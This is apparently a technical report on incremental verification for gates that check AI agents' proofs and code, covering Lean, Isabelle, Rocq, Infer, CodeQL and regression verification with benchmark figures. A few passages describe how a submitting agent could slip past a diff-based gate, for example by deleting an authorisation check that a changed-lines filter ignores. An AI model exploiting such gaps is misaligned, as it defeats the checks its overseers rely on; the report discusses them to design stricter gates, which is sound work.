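In a file with 100 equally slow theorems, Lean does about half the work of a full check after an edit to the 50th theorem, and a hundredth of it after an edit to the last. Boogie's per-function cache would reduce the work to a hundredth in both cases. An agent that expects to revise one theorem many times should put it at the end of its file or in a separate file. The wait can be shorter than the formula suggests because Lean elaborates proofs in parallel.

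Within a proof, a tactic that contains other tactics needs explicit support for this kind of reuse. Without it, editing the last line of a block makes Lean rerun the whole block. Lean 4.34 added support for blocks that begin with `set_option … in`, which changes a setting, such as a resource limit, for part of a proof. Lean 4.33 fixed a more common problem, in which pressing return after a tactic counted as a change to that tactic and made Lean rerun it and everything after it.

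All these results used to exist only in the memory of a running Lean process. A gate that started a new process for each submission lost them, which is one reason to keep Lean servers running for AI provers. Lean 4.32 added experimental options that save the elaboration state to a file at the end of one run and load it at the start of the next. Lean then reuses the saved state up to the first change in the text. Another option saves only the state after the imports. The same release made importing Mathlib about 10% faster, which helps even when Lean can't reuse anything.

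A gate can reuse saved elaboration results and still have the kernel check all the finished proof terms from scratch. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that one of the new kernels included with Lean checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. For a smaller project, a full kernel check after every revision may add too little to the wait to be worth making incremental.

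## What do Isabelle and Rocq keep between runs?

Lean stores its results file by file. Isabelle can instead save the prover's whole state after checking many *theories* (its term for source files) and start later runs from that state. Rocq compiles file by file like Lean, but for a few years researchers had a tool that selected individual Rocq proofs to re-check.

### Heaps, sessions and checkpoints

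Isabelle keeps work in three layers. A *heap* is a file that holds the prover's state after it has checked a group of theories. The command `isabelle build` creates the heap once, and later runs load it instead of checking those theories again. A *session* is a running Isabelle process that has loaded a heap and holds the text a client is working on. A *checkpoint* marks an earlier version of that text that the client can return to. Heaps survive a restart, but a session's results and checkpoints disappear when its process ends.

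Ren and Li (2026), in *Isabelle Pool Server*, measured all three. Their service keeps a pool of Isabelle sessions running and lends them to AI agents and training programs. The tests ran on a machine with 32 cores and 128 GB of memory, mostly on HOL-Analysis, a library of mathematical analysis. They used the library's own proofs and scripted variations of them, with no AI model involved, so the timings exclude however long a model would take to generate proofs.

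| What the client needs | Time |
|---|---|
| a new heap, built from source | 114 s for HOL-Library, 360 s for HOL-Analysis |
| a new session on an existing heap | 2 to 6 s, depending on the heap |
| a running session that another client has released | 2 ms |
| an earlier state, from a checkpoint | 4 ms |

A heap saves time only while its sources stay the same. If an agent edits a theory inside a project's heap, the service has to rebuild the heap, which can take minutes. The theory being edited should therefore stay outside the heap, with only its stable imports inside.

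### What Isabelle re-checks after an edit

Isabelle's editors and its server use a document model called PIDE. When a client sends an edit to a theory, PIDE keeps its results for everything above the edit and re-checks the commands below it, as Lean does in an editor. When Ren and Li inserted a trivial lemma near the top of a theory, Isabelle re-checked every later command, although none of them used the lemma.

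A batch build with `isabelle build` starts a new process and reuses nothing from earlier attempts at the theories it has to check. It checks them in full, so an edit to the last line takes as long to check as an edit to the first. AI agents that formalised Munkres's topology textbook worked this way, re-checking their whole development at every attempt.

Checkpoints use PIDE's handling of edits. A checkpoint records the text and the status of each command, and restoring it is an edit that returns the text to the recorded version. If the agent has only added text since the checkpoint, all the remaining text is above the edit, so Isabelle has nothing to re-check.

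To measure the saving, Ren and Li chose 200 proof states from 68 theories. At each one they checked the next piece of the theory and then returned to where they had started:

| Way back | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| restore a checkpoint | 4 ms | 200 ms |
| undo the last submission | 110 ms | 216 ms |
| replay the theory in the same session | 30 s | 165 s |
| replay the theory in a new session | 35 s | 169 s |

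Replay time depended on how much text came before the state. In the same session, the median replay took 8 seconds for states early in a theory and 91 seconds for late ones.

The wait for a verdict shrinks by much less than the table suggests, because Isabelle still has to check the new attempt, which took a median of 0.41 seconds. With a checkpoint, a new attempt at a proof late in a theory takes about 0.4 seconds instead of 91, roughly 220 times faster, and an attempt early in a theory is about 20 times faster.

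Replay is also a slow baseline. When Ren and Li ran batch builds of single theories, most with one proof altered, the median build took only 13.6 seconds. A warm session and a checkpoint are about 33 times faster than that. Some older Isabelle interfaces can also save proof states, but Ren and Li did not time them.

Checkpoints suit an agent that tries many proofs of one theorem. They help much less if the agent changes a definition at the top of the theory, since Isabelle then has to re-check everything below. Sessions in this service also have fixed imports and hold a single theory, so an agent whose revisions span several theories needs a different tool, such as PIDE AI, another interface to Isabelle that can hold a whole project.

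### When many sessions start together

Sessions save time only if the gate can reuse them. In another test, up to 32 clients worked through eight theories each, and every theory needed a new session because its imports were different. The table gives the median time to start a session and the number of theory blocks (a definition, say, or a theorem with its proof) that all the clients together verified per minute:

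| Clients | Session start | Blocks per minute, excluding starts | Blocks per minute, including starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 s | 132 | 113 |
| 8 | 8 s | 927 | 497 |
| 16 | 35 s | 1,677 | 789 |
| 32 | 156 s | 3,181 | 899 |

With 32 clients, starting a session took 156 seconds instead of 6, and clients spent 64% of their time waiting for sessions. Doubling the number of clients from 16 to 32 raised the overall rate by only 14%. Memory was not the bottleneck, since use peaked at 28 GB, but Ren and Li did not look further for the cause. A gate can avoid most of this wait by starting sessions before the work arrives, or by giving each agent problems that share the same imports.

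Memory limits how many sessions a machine can keep warm. A session on the HOL-Analysis heap needs about 1.3 GB, so 100 GB holds 77 of them after the service's fixed overhead. With a 48 GB limit, the service admitted 27 sessions and refused the 28th so that the running ones did not crash.

A session's memory use can also grow. Ren and Li submitted proof steps that rewrite an expression forever, and the service stopped each step at its time limit and removed its text. But after a 120-second loop, the process typically still held 7 GB of extra memory, as much as five or six new sessions use. An agent that often submits such steps will eventually need a fresh session, and the service leaves closing the old one to the client.

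### Selecting proofs in Rocq

Rocq compiles each source file to a `.vo` file. The standard build uses `make`, which uses file timestamps to determine what to recompile. After any edit to a file, even an added comment, `make` recompiles that file and every file that imports it, directly or indirectly.

In 2017, Celik, Palmskog and Gligoric introduced a finer method, *regression proof selection*, in *ICOQ*. They borrowed the idea from software testing, where tools run only the tests that a change could affect.

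Proofs that end with `Qed` make this possible. Such a proof is *opaque*: as with Lean's private proofs, the rest of the project can use only the statement. Rocq can therefore process all the definitions and statements first and check each proof later as a separate task. Version 8.5 had added a quick compilation mode that did this. After a revision, iCoq works as follows:

1. It compares checksums to find the source files that have changed.
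2. It quick-compiles those files and the files that depend on them, skipping the proofs.
3. It computes a checksum for each definition and statement from Rocq's internal form, and for each proof from its text, without comments and spacing. It can't use the internal form of a proof, because producing that would mean running the proof.
4. It marks everything that has changed and everything that depends on a changed definition or statement.
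5. It checks the marked proofs and records what each one used, ready for the next revision.

Celik and his co-authors illustrate this with a small project about a function, `alternate`, that interleaves two lists:

```
Alternate.v      alternate           the function
                 alt                 a relation describing its result
                 alt_alternate       lemma about alternate and alt
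AltLem.v         alt_exists          lemma about alt only
AlternateLem.v   alternate_alt       lemma about alternate and alt
                 alternate_correct   follows from the two lemmas about both
```

If the author rewrites the body of `alternate`, `make` recompiles all three files, because the other two import `Alternate.v`. iCoq checks three of the four proofs and skips `alt_exists`. If the author changes just the proof of `alt_alternate`, iCoq checks only that proof.

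### Savings on real revision histories

Celik and colleagues replayed 24 revisions of each of three large projects. The baseline in the "clean build" column is checking every proof from scratch, as automatic build services usually do. The baseline in the last column is running `make` on a developer's machine that still has the old compiled files.

| Project | Proofs iCoq checked | Speed-up, clean build | Speed-up, developer's machine |
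|---|---|---|---|
| Flocq, floating-point arithmetic | 10% | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| UniMath, mathematics | 5% | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Verdi, distributed systems | 7% | 9.6 | 2.6 |

The speed-up is smaller than you would expect from the share of proofs skipped, because iCoq must still process the definitions and statements of the affected files and analyse their dependencies. Most of Flocq's proofs are also quick to check, so skipping them saves little time.

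The figure of 9.6 for Verdi is probably too optimistic for an AI agent. Sixteen of Verdi's 24 revisions affected no proofs, and iCoq finished most of them in under four seconds, whereas an agent's submissions nearly always change a definition or a proof. Seven revisions after the initial one affected at least one proof, and iCoq was about 5 times as fast as a clean build across those seven combined. The individual speed-ups ranged from 1.15, when a change affected 1,693 of 2,697 proofs, to 21, when it affected three.

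On a developer's machine, iCoq's speedup over `make` depended heavily on which file had changed. One revision that affected three proofs took 1,352 seconds with `make` and 10 with iCoq. Another that also affected three proofs took 6 seconds with `make` and 9 with iCoq, presumably because few other files imported the edited ones.

A year later, Palmskog, Celik and Gligoric (2018), in *piCoq*, combined selection with parallel checking. The table shows total times in seconds for clean builds of 14 to 24 revisions of each project:

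| Project | All proofs, 1 process | All proofs, 4 processes | Selected proofs, 1 process | Selected proofs, 4 processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coquelicot | 1,807 | 1,187 | 733 | 480 |
| Finmap | 647 | 550 | 259 | 160 |
| Flocq | 893 | 512 | 320 | 196 |
| Fomegac | 278 | 262 | 188 | 135 |
| Surface Effects | 8,713 | 8,629 | 4,116 | 2,352 |
| Verdi | 35,714 | 10,947 | 3,542 | 1,248 |

Palmskog and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 28.6 times, based on the first and last columns for Verdi. A gate with four cores would already be using them, so the second column is a fairer baseline. piCoq is 1.9 to 8.8 times as fast as that baseline.

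In Surface Effects, running four processes hardly helped when each one checked whole files, probably because the files had to wait for one another or one file took most of the time. Once Rocq could check proofs separately, the processes could share the work.

iCoq has gaps that matter more at a gate than on a developer's machine. It does not track changes to custom tactics. If an author breaks a tactic that a hundred proofs use, iCoq leaves all hundred unchecked. Their statements are still true, because the old proofs were valid and nothing they relied on has changed, but the project no longer builds from source. Separate checking also skips Rocq's *universe constraints*, which stop definitions from referring to themselves in paradoxical ways. Rocq can only check these for a project as a whole.

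### What Rocq offers now

Neither iCoq nor piCoq works with today's Rocq. iCoq's installation notes specify a modified version of Coq 8.5.3, and piCoq builds on the same components. Rocq also no longer has the quick compilation mode they relied on. The documentation of Coq 8.18 in OCaml's *package coq-core* still lists it, but the page for version 8.20.1 does not. Rocq (2026) released version 9.2 in March, and OCaml's *package rocq-runtime* lists three compilation modes for it: the ordinary one, `vos` and `vok`.

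Rocq's *coq commands* explains the pair. With `-vos`, Rocq skips opaque proofs and writes an interface file containing only what other files need. With `-vok`, it checks a file completely, proofs included, but reads only the interface files of its imports. Suppose `B.v` imports `A.v`:

```
rocq compile -vos A.v    # definitions and statements of A
rocq compile -vos B.v    # definitions and statements of B
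rocq compile -vok A.v    # all proofs in A
rocq compile -vok B.v    # all proofs in B
```

The last two commands can run at the same time, since checking B's proofs doesn't require A's. An agent can use `-vos` alone to quickly check whether a changed definition still fits the rest of the project. The gate must run `-vok` on every file whose proofs the change could affect, because `-vos` accepts any opaque proof, even a wrong one.

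This pair gives Rocq much of the parallelism of the older mode, but it doesn't select which proofs to recheck, as iCoq does. Editing one proof in a file with 500 means checking all 500. `-vok` doesn't write a `.vo` file, so a gate that uses Rocq's separate checker, `rocqchk`, to validate the compiled library still needs an ordinary build.

### A proof that took hours to check

Reuse between files is not enough when a single file takes hours to check. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. AI agents used Rocq to prove that existing C code in liblzma, a widely used compression library, makes no invalid memory accesses. The agents wrote the proofs, and people approved the contracts.

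The largest function, `lzma_decode`, has 338 lines of C, or 1,934 after macro expansion. Its proof has 183,268 lines and took the agents 1,595 sessions over 70 days. In this project, checking one file could take hours and up to 20 GB of memory. Running the ordinary compiler after each edit would have meant checking the whole file again.

The agents instead used `rocq-lsp`, a server that keeps its results for the part of a file above an edit. Shlyakhtun and colleagues extended the tool that connects agents to it in several ways:

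- An agent can check a file only up to a chosen point, so a slow proof further down doesn't delay the answer.
- A timeout no longer ends the session. Before this change, every timeout could cost the agent all its warm results.
- The server can free memory when it runs short without discarding the whole cache.
- It can save a checked file as a snapshot, which a new session loads in seconds.

Each restart without a snapshot lost the cached results, so the whole file had to be checked again. Agents sometimes mistakenly used the ordinary compiler instead, so a script blocked that command.

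One huge proof was hard to work on even with a warm server. Adding a helper lemma near the top made Rocq repeat everything between it and the main proof. Rocq also kept every open goal in memory while an agent worked on one of them, and only one agent could edit the file at a time.

Another new tool addressed all three problems by moving a goal, with all its assumptions, out of the unfinished proof and into a new file as a separate lemma. An agent proved the lemma there in its own warm session, and a single step in the main proof then applied it. The proof of `lzma_decode` ended up with 28 such files, which different agents could work on at once, each re-checking only its own part.

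The main proof can change while an agent is working on a detached goal, so the tool stores a hash of the original goal, like a cache key, and compares it with the hash of the current one. This comparison is only an aid during development. In the finished proof, Rocq checks that the lemma proves the goal.

The paper gives no times for the same proof before and after splitting, so the size of the gain is unknown. Splitting may also have created extra work, because agents that each see only one file can easily prove the same fact again. About 42% of the lines in the 28 files belong to passages that several proofs repeat word for word, and one argument about the decoder's state appears 63 times. If the agents had proved each repeated fact once in a shared file, Rocq would have had much less to check.

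Some proof steps also finished instantly in a warm session but exceeded a 300-second limit in a cold one, so an agent could see its proof succeed and then have a clean check reject it. The same problem is likely to arise at a gate. Agents tended to mistake these timeouts for flaws in their reasoning and looked for errors that were not there.

Once the proofs were complete, agents profiled the files and rewrote the slow steps. Most of the files they worked on became at least 30% faster to check. In one case, Rocq was expanding a large nested record every time a proof read one of its fields, which took 40 seconds or more. An agent had each proof establish the field's value once and reuse it, which cut each later read to milliseconds.

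## How does an analysis confined to the code change work?

The checkers described so far compare code with written contracts or theorems, which most software lacks. Infer, a static analyser that Facebook (now Meta) has developed since 2013, needs neither, because it looks for general errors such as null-pointer use and memory leaks. For each procedure it infers a *summary*, which records what must hold when the procedure is called and what holds when it returns. Infer derives the summary from the procedure's own code and the summaries of the procedures it calls, without examining its callers. After a change, Infer needs to recompute summaries only for the changed procedures and for any procedure that relies on a summary that is now different.

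### Inferring a precondition

O'Hearn (2023), in *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*, works through an example much like this C procedure:

```
item *build(item *y) {
  item *x = new_item();   // a list with one item
  item *z = new_item();   // another
  append(x, y);
  append(x, z);
  return x;
}
```

Suppose Infer already has a summary for `append`. According to the summary, `append` needs two lists in separate parts of memory, and its first argument is still a list afterwards. A list may be empty.

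| Call | Infer has | `append` needs | Missing | Untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `append(x, y)` | lists `x` and `z` | lists `x` and `y` | list `y` | list `z` |
| `append(x, z)` | lists `x` and `z` | lists `x` and `z` | nothing | nothing |

At the first call, nothing guarantees that `y` is a list, so Infer makes this a precondition of `build`. The call does not touch `z`, so `z` is still a list when the second call requires it to be one. The finished summary is that `build` requires `y` to be a list and returns a list.

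In symbols, Infer solves this problem at each call:

*H ∗ A ⊢ H′ ∗ F*

Here *H* is what holds before the call and *H′* is what the called procedure requires. The sign ∗ joins facts about separate parts of memory, and ⊢ means "implies". Infer has to find *A*, the missing assumption, and *F*, the part of memory the call leaves alone. Logicians call the search for *A* alone *abduction* and the search for both *bi-abduction*.

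If the author swaps the two lines that create `x` and `z`, the summary of `build` stays the same and its callers need no new analysis. But suppose the author adds a line at the start of `build` that reads the first item of `y`. The precondition of `build` now also requires that `y` not be empty. A caller that passes an empty list will crash the program, even though nobody has edited that caller. An analysis of the edited lines alone would miss the error.

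*Non-Termination Proving* (Vanegue, Villard and colleagues, 2025) describes how Infer schedules its analysis of procedures. When Infer reaches a call, it looks for the called procedure's summary in a database. If there is none, it pauses and analyses that procedure first. If it has no source code for the procedure, or is already analysing it because of recursion, it uses a rule of thumb instead. With recursive procedures, the order of analysis can determine whether Infer finds a bug, but Infer always uses the same order, so the results are reproducible.

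### Infer at Facebook

In *Moving Fast with Software Verification*, Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues describe Infer's early deployment on Facebook's Android and iPhone apps, which had millions of lines of code. Every night, Infer analysed the whole codebase, which could take over four hours, and stored the summaries. When a developer submitted a change for review, Infer used these summaries to analyse only the modified functions and those that depended on them, then posted its findings as comments on the relevant lines. It had to do this within ten minutes on average, for thousands of changes a day.

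Cutting the wait from four hours to ten minutes would be a 24-fold reduction, but this is not a measured speedup, because ten minutes is a target and four hours is a rough maximum. O'Hearn's *Continuous Reasoning* (2018) is named for this way of working, in which formal analysis follows a codebase as it changes.

Newer Infer checks cover even larger codebases. Vanegue and colleagues built one that finds endless loops and endless recursion. Its recursion check has run at code review on Meta's hundreds of millions of lines of Hack, a language derived from PHP. Within a few weeks it had stopped tens of endlessly recursive functions from entering the codebase, with almost no false alarms.

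A full run of this tool on a 32-core server analysed the 26 million lines of the Linux kernel in 10 minutes 35 seconds. The multimedia toolkit MP4Box took 45 minutes despite having fewer than a million lines, so codebase size is a poor guide to how much time analysing only the change would save.

### The 0% and 70% fix rates

In 2014, Facebook's developers fixed about 70% of the errors that Infer reported at code review. They had fixed about 0% when Infer ran as an overnight batch on code already in the main codebase. O'Hearn calls the difference "a stark lesson", since the analysis was the same both times.

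People often cite the comparison as evidence that fast feedback matters, but several things changed together:

- **Timing.** Developers got the report while the change was still under review.
- **Context.** They still had the code in mind. Calcagno and colleagues blame the batch mode's poor results partly on the effort of switching back to old code.
- **Recipient.** The report went to the author of the change. In the batch trial, the Infer team had to guess who should fix each error.
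- **Relevance.** A comment on a new change usually concerned something the author had just done, whereas the batch list included errors from any period.

The batch trial was also small, with 20 to 30 reports assigned to developers. A difference as large as 0% against 70% is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show whether a verdict after one minute would have led to more fixes than one after ten. To isolate the effect of latency, Facebook would have had to send the same reports to the same authors after different delays.

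The result is even weaker evidence about AI agents. Facebook's developers could ignore a comment, but an agent facing a gate has to deal with each rejection before its work is accepted. An agent also doesn't stop overnight and lose interest in the change, so a faster check mainly lets it make more attempts per hour.

### Reporting only new errors

Someone who runs an analyser on an old codebase for the first time may get hundreds of warnings. A developer who has changed ten lines mostly wants to know which warnings are new. Many tools find out by comparing the position and text of the warnings with a stored list, but Logozzo, Lahiri and colleagues, in *Verification Modulo Versions*, show that this can hide new errors. Here is a variant of one of their examples:

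```
Old version:              New version:
n = read_count()          n = read_count()
assert n > 0              n = n - 2
                          assert n > 0
```

If the checker has no information about `read_count`, it warns about the assertion in both versions. The two assertions have the same text, so a text-based filter may hide the warning about the new version. But if `read_count` returns 1 or 2, the old version works and the new one fails.

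*Verification modulo versions* compares the meanings of the two versions instead. The checker infers from the old version that `n` must be positive after the call, and adds this to the new version as an assumption. The new assertion still fails, so the checker reports it. If the programmer had also changed the assertion to `n > -12`, it would pass under the assumption, and the checker would report nothing.

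In this example, the condition `n > 0` is both necessary and sufficient for the old version to work. In larger programs the two can differ, and so do the guarantees:

| Condition taken from the old version | What an alarm means | What no alarm means |
|---|---|---|
| sufficient: ensures that the old version works | the new version needs more than the old one did, if the checker is precise enough | nothing |
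| necessary: holds in every error-free run of the old version | possibly a new error | no error under the conditions of the old version's good runs |

Logozzo and colleagues used necessary conditions in a checker for C#. They compared versions, about three months apart, of the three largest projects in an open-source framework. Warnings on the new versions fell from 826 to 226 (a 72.6% drop).

This method does not show that the new version is correct. Suppose the author edits some other line and leaves `assert n > 0` directly after the call. If `read_count` can return 0, both versions fail, but the assumption that `n` is positive hides the failure in the new one. If the old version fails on every run, it has no error-free runs, so any condition holds in all of them, even one that can never be true. Assuming such a condition makes the new version pass automatically.

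A gate that has already proved every obligation in the old version gains little from this method, because there are no old warnings to hide. The method is more useful for adding a gate to an existing codebase. The gate can start by rejecting only new errors and become stricter as people remove the old ones. It should take its assumptions from the last accepted version, because otherwise an agent could submit a broken version and have its next attempt judged against that one.

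### Proving that old and new versions agree

*Regression verification* checks whether two versions of a program give the same results. The old version serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one. In *Regression Verification*, Strichman and Godlin combine two versions of a C program into a single program that runs both on the same inputs and asserts that their outputs match. They then check the combined program with CBMC, the bounded model checker described earlier.

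To keep the effort in proportion to the change, they replace each unchanged function with an *uninterpreted function*. The solver ignores the function's body and assumes only that equal inputs give equal outputs:

*x = x′ ⟹ f(x) = f′(x′)*

A function's inputs and outputs include any global variables it reads or writes. If a function changes, its callers no longer qualify for this shortcut unless the tool can prove that the old and new versions are equivalent.

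The method `SumOfOdds` from the beginning of this report adds up odd numbers in a loop. Suppose one author replaces the loop with `n * n`, and another changes the loop condition from `k < n` to `k != n`:

| Input | Original | With `n * n` | With `k != n` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | never ends |

A comparison that ignores the precondition `n >= 0` reports that the first two versions differ when `n` is −1. Somebody then has to decide whether the difference matters. Strichman and Godlin note that a single change can produce an exponential number of such differences, too many to approve one by one.

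Regression verification can also miss nontermination, because it usually aims for *partial equivalence*, which Strichman and Veitsman (2016) define in *Regression Verification for unbalanced recursive functions* as equal outputs from executions that terminate. By this definition, the version with `k != n` is equivalent to the original, even though it hangs on every negative input. Equivalence also preserves old mistakes, so if the original returned the wrong sum, an equivalent version would too.

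A gate can still use equivalence to decide what to re-verify. *Boost the Impact of Continuous Formal Verification in Industry* (Monteiro, Gadelha and Cordeiro, 2019) proposes two steps. The first compares the structure of the old and new code to catch trivial edits such as renaming. The second tries to prove equivalence within a time limit. If time runs out, the tool assumes that the versions differ, which is safe because a wrong guess only leads to an unnecessary check. However, the check that follows covers only the situations that existing tests set up, with arbitrary values in place of the tests' inputs, so a gate would need to replace it with a full proof.

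Bug fixes cause trouble for equivalence because they are supposed to change the result. Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Contracts Suffice*, give the example of a function that shrinks a box. The old version reduces the width but forgets the height, and the new version reduces both. A caller that reads only the width cannot be affected by the fix. Their tool proves this as follows:

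1. A language model proposes a contract for the old function, which specifies the new width and allows any height.
2. A verifier proves that the old function satisfies the contract.
3. The tool replaces the old function with the contract and proves that the new function always gives the same width.

If the model proposes a wrong contract, the second step rejects it. On a public set of paired C programs, the tool never wrongly proved two versions equivalent, and it found nine pairs mislabelled as equivalent.

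The proof covers what this caller uses, so a caller that also reads the height would need its own proof. It doesn't show that the old width was right or that the new function terminates. This guarantee is useful for ordinary code that works well and has no specification. For a gate with a formal specification, equivalence helps only if the old version has already met that specification. Even then, equal outputs are not enough, because the new version could read outside an array and still return the right value. Charalambous and colleagues therefore also count new memory errors as regressions.

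### CodeQL and Amazon's proofs

CodeQL, GitHub's security scanner, turns source code into a database and searches it for patterns that suggest vulnerabilities. In May 2025, GitHub introduced analysis of only new or changed code for JavaScript, TypeScript, Java, Ruby and Python (*Incremental security analysis makes CodeQL up to 20% faster in pull requests*, 2025). It extended this to CodeQL's other languages in September, but scans of C# and C/C++ became only about 5% faster (*Incremental security analysis with CodeQL is now available for all languages*, 2025).

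A second technique saved more time. GitHub now caches a database of the main codebase, builds a small one for the files that a proposed change touches, and combines the two. In March 2026, GitHub (2026) reported speed-ups for most languages from more than 100,000 repositories. In June, GitHub (2026) added C/C++ and Go, with data from more than 15,000. The table groups repositories by how long a full scan takes:

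| Language | Under 3 minutes | 3 to 7 minutes | Over 7 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript/TypeScript | 29% | 47% | 70% |
| Python | 11% | 57% | 70% |
| Ruby | 10% | 43% | 63% |
| Java | 22% | 32% | 51% |
| C/C++ | 17% | 34% | 46% |
| Go | 9% | 16% | 25% |
| C# | 4% | 6% | 8% |

If 70% means the scan takes 70% less time, a ten-minute scan now takes three minutes. Short scans gain less, probably because fixed steps such as fetching the cached database take up more of the total time. These savings are much smaller than with Infer, which takes ten minutes instead of four hours, although GitHub's *Using incremental analysis with the CodeQL CLI* says scans can be up to ten times faster for teams that run the tool themselves.

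The same page shows why a gate could not simply adopt CodeQL's rules. One of them restricts alerts to lines that the author has added or modified, and a deleted line leaves nothing to match. Suppose an agent deletes this line and changes nothing else:

```
if (!is_admin(user)) return;
```

The dangerous operation below it is now open to everyone, but the filter hides any alert about the operation because that code has not changed. GitHub tells users to add a dummy entry when a change contains only deletions, because the filter would otherwise let every alert through. A full scan of the main branch could still find the problem after the merge. That may be acceptable for a code review tool, but a gate has to find the problem before the merge.

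Amazon does the opposite for some of its most sensitive code, rerunning the proofs on every change. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Dodds, Launchbury and Magill describe this for s2n, a library that encrypts network connections, and say the proofs stop incorrect code from entering production. Amazon Science's *How to integrate formal proofs into software development* describes a similar system that reruns the prover on a general-purpose C library as soon as a developer checks in new code.

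Such proofs can survive many, but not all, edits without human help. By 2020, the proofs in Amazon's automatic checks covered nearly 3,000 lines of C, up from about 200 in 2017. HCSS's *Verification is Engineering* (2020) reports a "huge increase" in the effort of keeping them up to date.

The newest examples are Amazon's implementations of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two cryptographic standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Kostic and Chapman (2026), in *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*, count 384 CBMC proofs for the C code and 63 proofs in HOL Light, a proof assistant, for the hand-written assembly. Kostic (2026) explains that automatic checks keep the proofs consistent with the code, and that the CBMC proofs use contracts. An edit inside one C function should therefore affect only that function's proof, even if the system reruns all of them.

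AI now drafts some of the assembly proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a first version of the missing ML-DSA proof from the ML-KEM code, its proof and the corresponding ML-DSA code, and Kostic then corrected it. Two such proofs took two weeks in total. Kostic and Chapman expect agents to later alternate between optimising code and proving it again, which would make the time each proof run takes matter much more.

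### What a gate needs in addition

Infer and CodeQL are bug-finding tools, so they are useful if they find many real errors and raise few false alarms, even if they miss some errors. But a gate has to prove that there are no errors of the kind it checks for.

According to O'Hearn, a bug finder can skip some paths through the program if it keeps accurate information about the paths it follows, while a proof that a program has no bugs can leave out details but has to cover every path. Skipping paths saves a lot of time. When O'Hearn's team limited an Infer check for C++ to 20 alternative states instead of 50, the check ran 2.75 times faster and still found 97% of the issues. A formal gate can't skip paths this way, because the error in an agent's next submission might be among the 3% that the faster check misses.

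The original version of Infer aimed to cover every path, but only within a simplified model of the program. Calcagno and colleagues say the model leaves out concurrency, so even a correct proof in the model does not guarantee that Infer has caught every bug in a real app.

| Situation | A bug finder can | A gate must |
|---|---|---|
| the old version contains errors | hide them | reject until they are fixed |
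| a called function has no source code | guess what it does | rely on a trusted contract or allow for any behaviour |
| a changed function has many callers | skip some of them | follow the change until it has no further effect |
| time runs out | report what it has found | reject |
| the tool cannot build the code | report nothing | reject |

The first row means a gate has to start from a full check in which everything passed. A database of summaries like Infer's is not enough, because some procedures may have no summary and others may contain known errors.

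For the third row, *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* describes an existing method with a safe stopping rule. After a change, the tool checks whether the old summaries of the affected functions still cover everything those functions can do. If so, their callers' proofs remain valid and the tool can stop. This test accepts more changes than checking whether the old and new summaries match, because a function that now does less than before also passes. It works only if the summaries cover every possible behaviour, so a summary that lists only some of the ways a function can fail is not enough.

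The last row causes trouble in practice, because a tool that has analysed nothing also reports no errors. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) tested two versions of Infer on C and C++ code with known vulnerabilities from about a decade of development. The build failed in 232 cases with the older version and 108 with the newer one, mostly because parts of the projects' source code were missing. Even when Infer had recorded the changed files, it may not have analysed the vulnerable code. A gate therefore needs a list of every obligation that the change could affect, and should accept the change only when it has a proof for each.

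## How fast is the verdict when an AI keeps revising its answer?

An AI system usually gets a proof accepted only after several rejections. In a typical example from *VERITAS*, which proves Lean theorems with general-purpose language models, the task was to show that any number above 10 that is both a square and a cube is at least 64. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote five complete proofs at once, and Lean rejected all of them at the same step, a bound on the cube root. VERITAS kept the five steps before it and gave the model Lean's error message and the remaining goal. In the next round, the model proved the bound by a different argument, and Lean accepted the proof.

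Unlike a person typing in an editor, an agent makes many attempts at one target, often several at a time. Each attempt may replace the whole proof, so there is little to reuse inside the target, but everything above it stays the same.

Storing verdicts on whole programs doesn't help much when an AI keeps revising its answer, because the program usually changes between attempts. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, agents wrote Dafny and Nagini programs with proofs. When they tried again after a failed first submission, they had changed the program in 85% to 99% of cases. The revisions were worth checking, since late in training between 47% and 89% of the runs that began with a failed submission ended in a verified program.

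The same study also gets duplicates from a second model, which rewrites the proof annotations of each Dafny submission. The verifier checks that version too. The second model returned the program unchanged in 47.5% of cases, so a stored verdict should make the extra check unnecessary in those cases.

### One theorem, many candidates

LeanProbe is a checker for repeated attempts at one theorem. Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues (2026), in *LeanFlow*, present it as part of a system in which AI agents turn mathematics papers into Lean projects. Suppose an agent has to prove `target` in this file:

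```
import Mathlib

theorem helper : ... := by ...    -- accepted earlier

-- LeanProbe stores the environment at this point

theorem target : ... := by ...    -- each candidate goes here

theorem later : ... := by ...     -- LeanProbe ignores this for now
```

LeanProbe first runs a *prepare* step, which checks the imports and everything above `target` and stores the resulting environment, Lean's record of the definitions and theorems available at that point. It then runs a *check* step on each candidate, starting from the stored environment. A failed candidate leaves the environment unchanged. When a complete proof passes, LeanProbe adds it to the environment and the agent can move on to `later`.

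Lean's editor mode also keeps its results for the code above an edit, but it elaborates `later` again after every change to `target`, which LeanProbe does not. When a candidate fails, LeanProbe also returns it to the model with the error and the open goal as comments next to the failing line.

Milikić and colleagues tested LeanProbe on short mathematical examples and longer extracts from computer science projects. On average, a check against the stored environment took 0.01 to 0.05 seconds, depending on the group of examples, while checking the full file with ordinary Lean took 1.5 to 3.9 seconds. When they restarted LeanProbe for every check, it was about as slow as ordinary Lean, so the time saved comes from reusing the stored environment.

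The prepare step costs about as much as a full check, so the gain depends on the number of candidates, *n*:

*time with LeanProbe = prepare + n × cached check*

*time with full checks = n × full check*

For a group of theorems about binary heaps, a data structure for finding the smallest item quickly, the prepare step took an average of 2.931 seconds, a cached check 0.049 seconds and a full check 2.576 seconds. The table applies the formula to these averages. Its last column adds one full check at the end because LeanFlow uses LeanProbe only for feedback and accepts a proof after an ordinary build.

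| Candidates | Full checks | LeanProbe | Speed-up | Speed-up with a final full check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 s | 3.0 s | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5.2 s | 3.0 s | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 25.8 s | 3.4 s | 7.5 | 4.3 |
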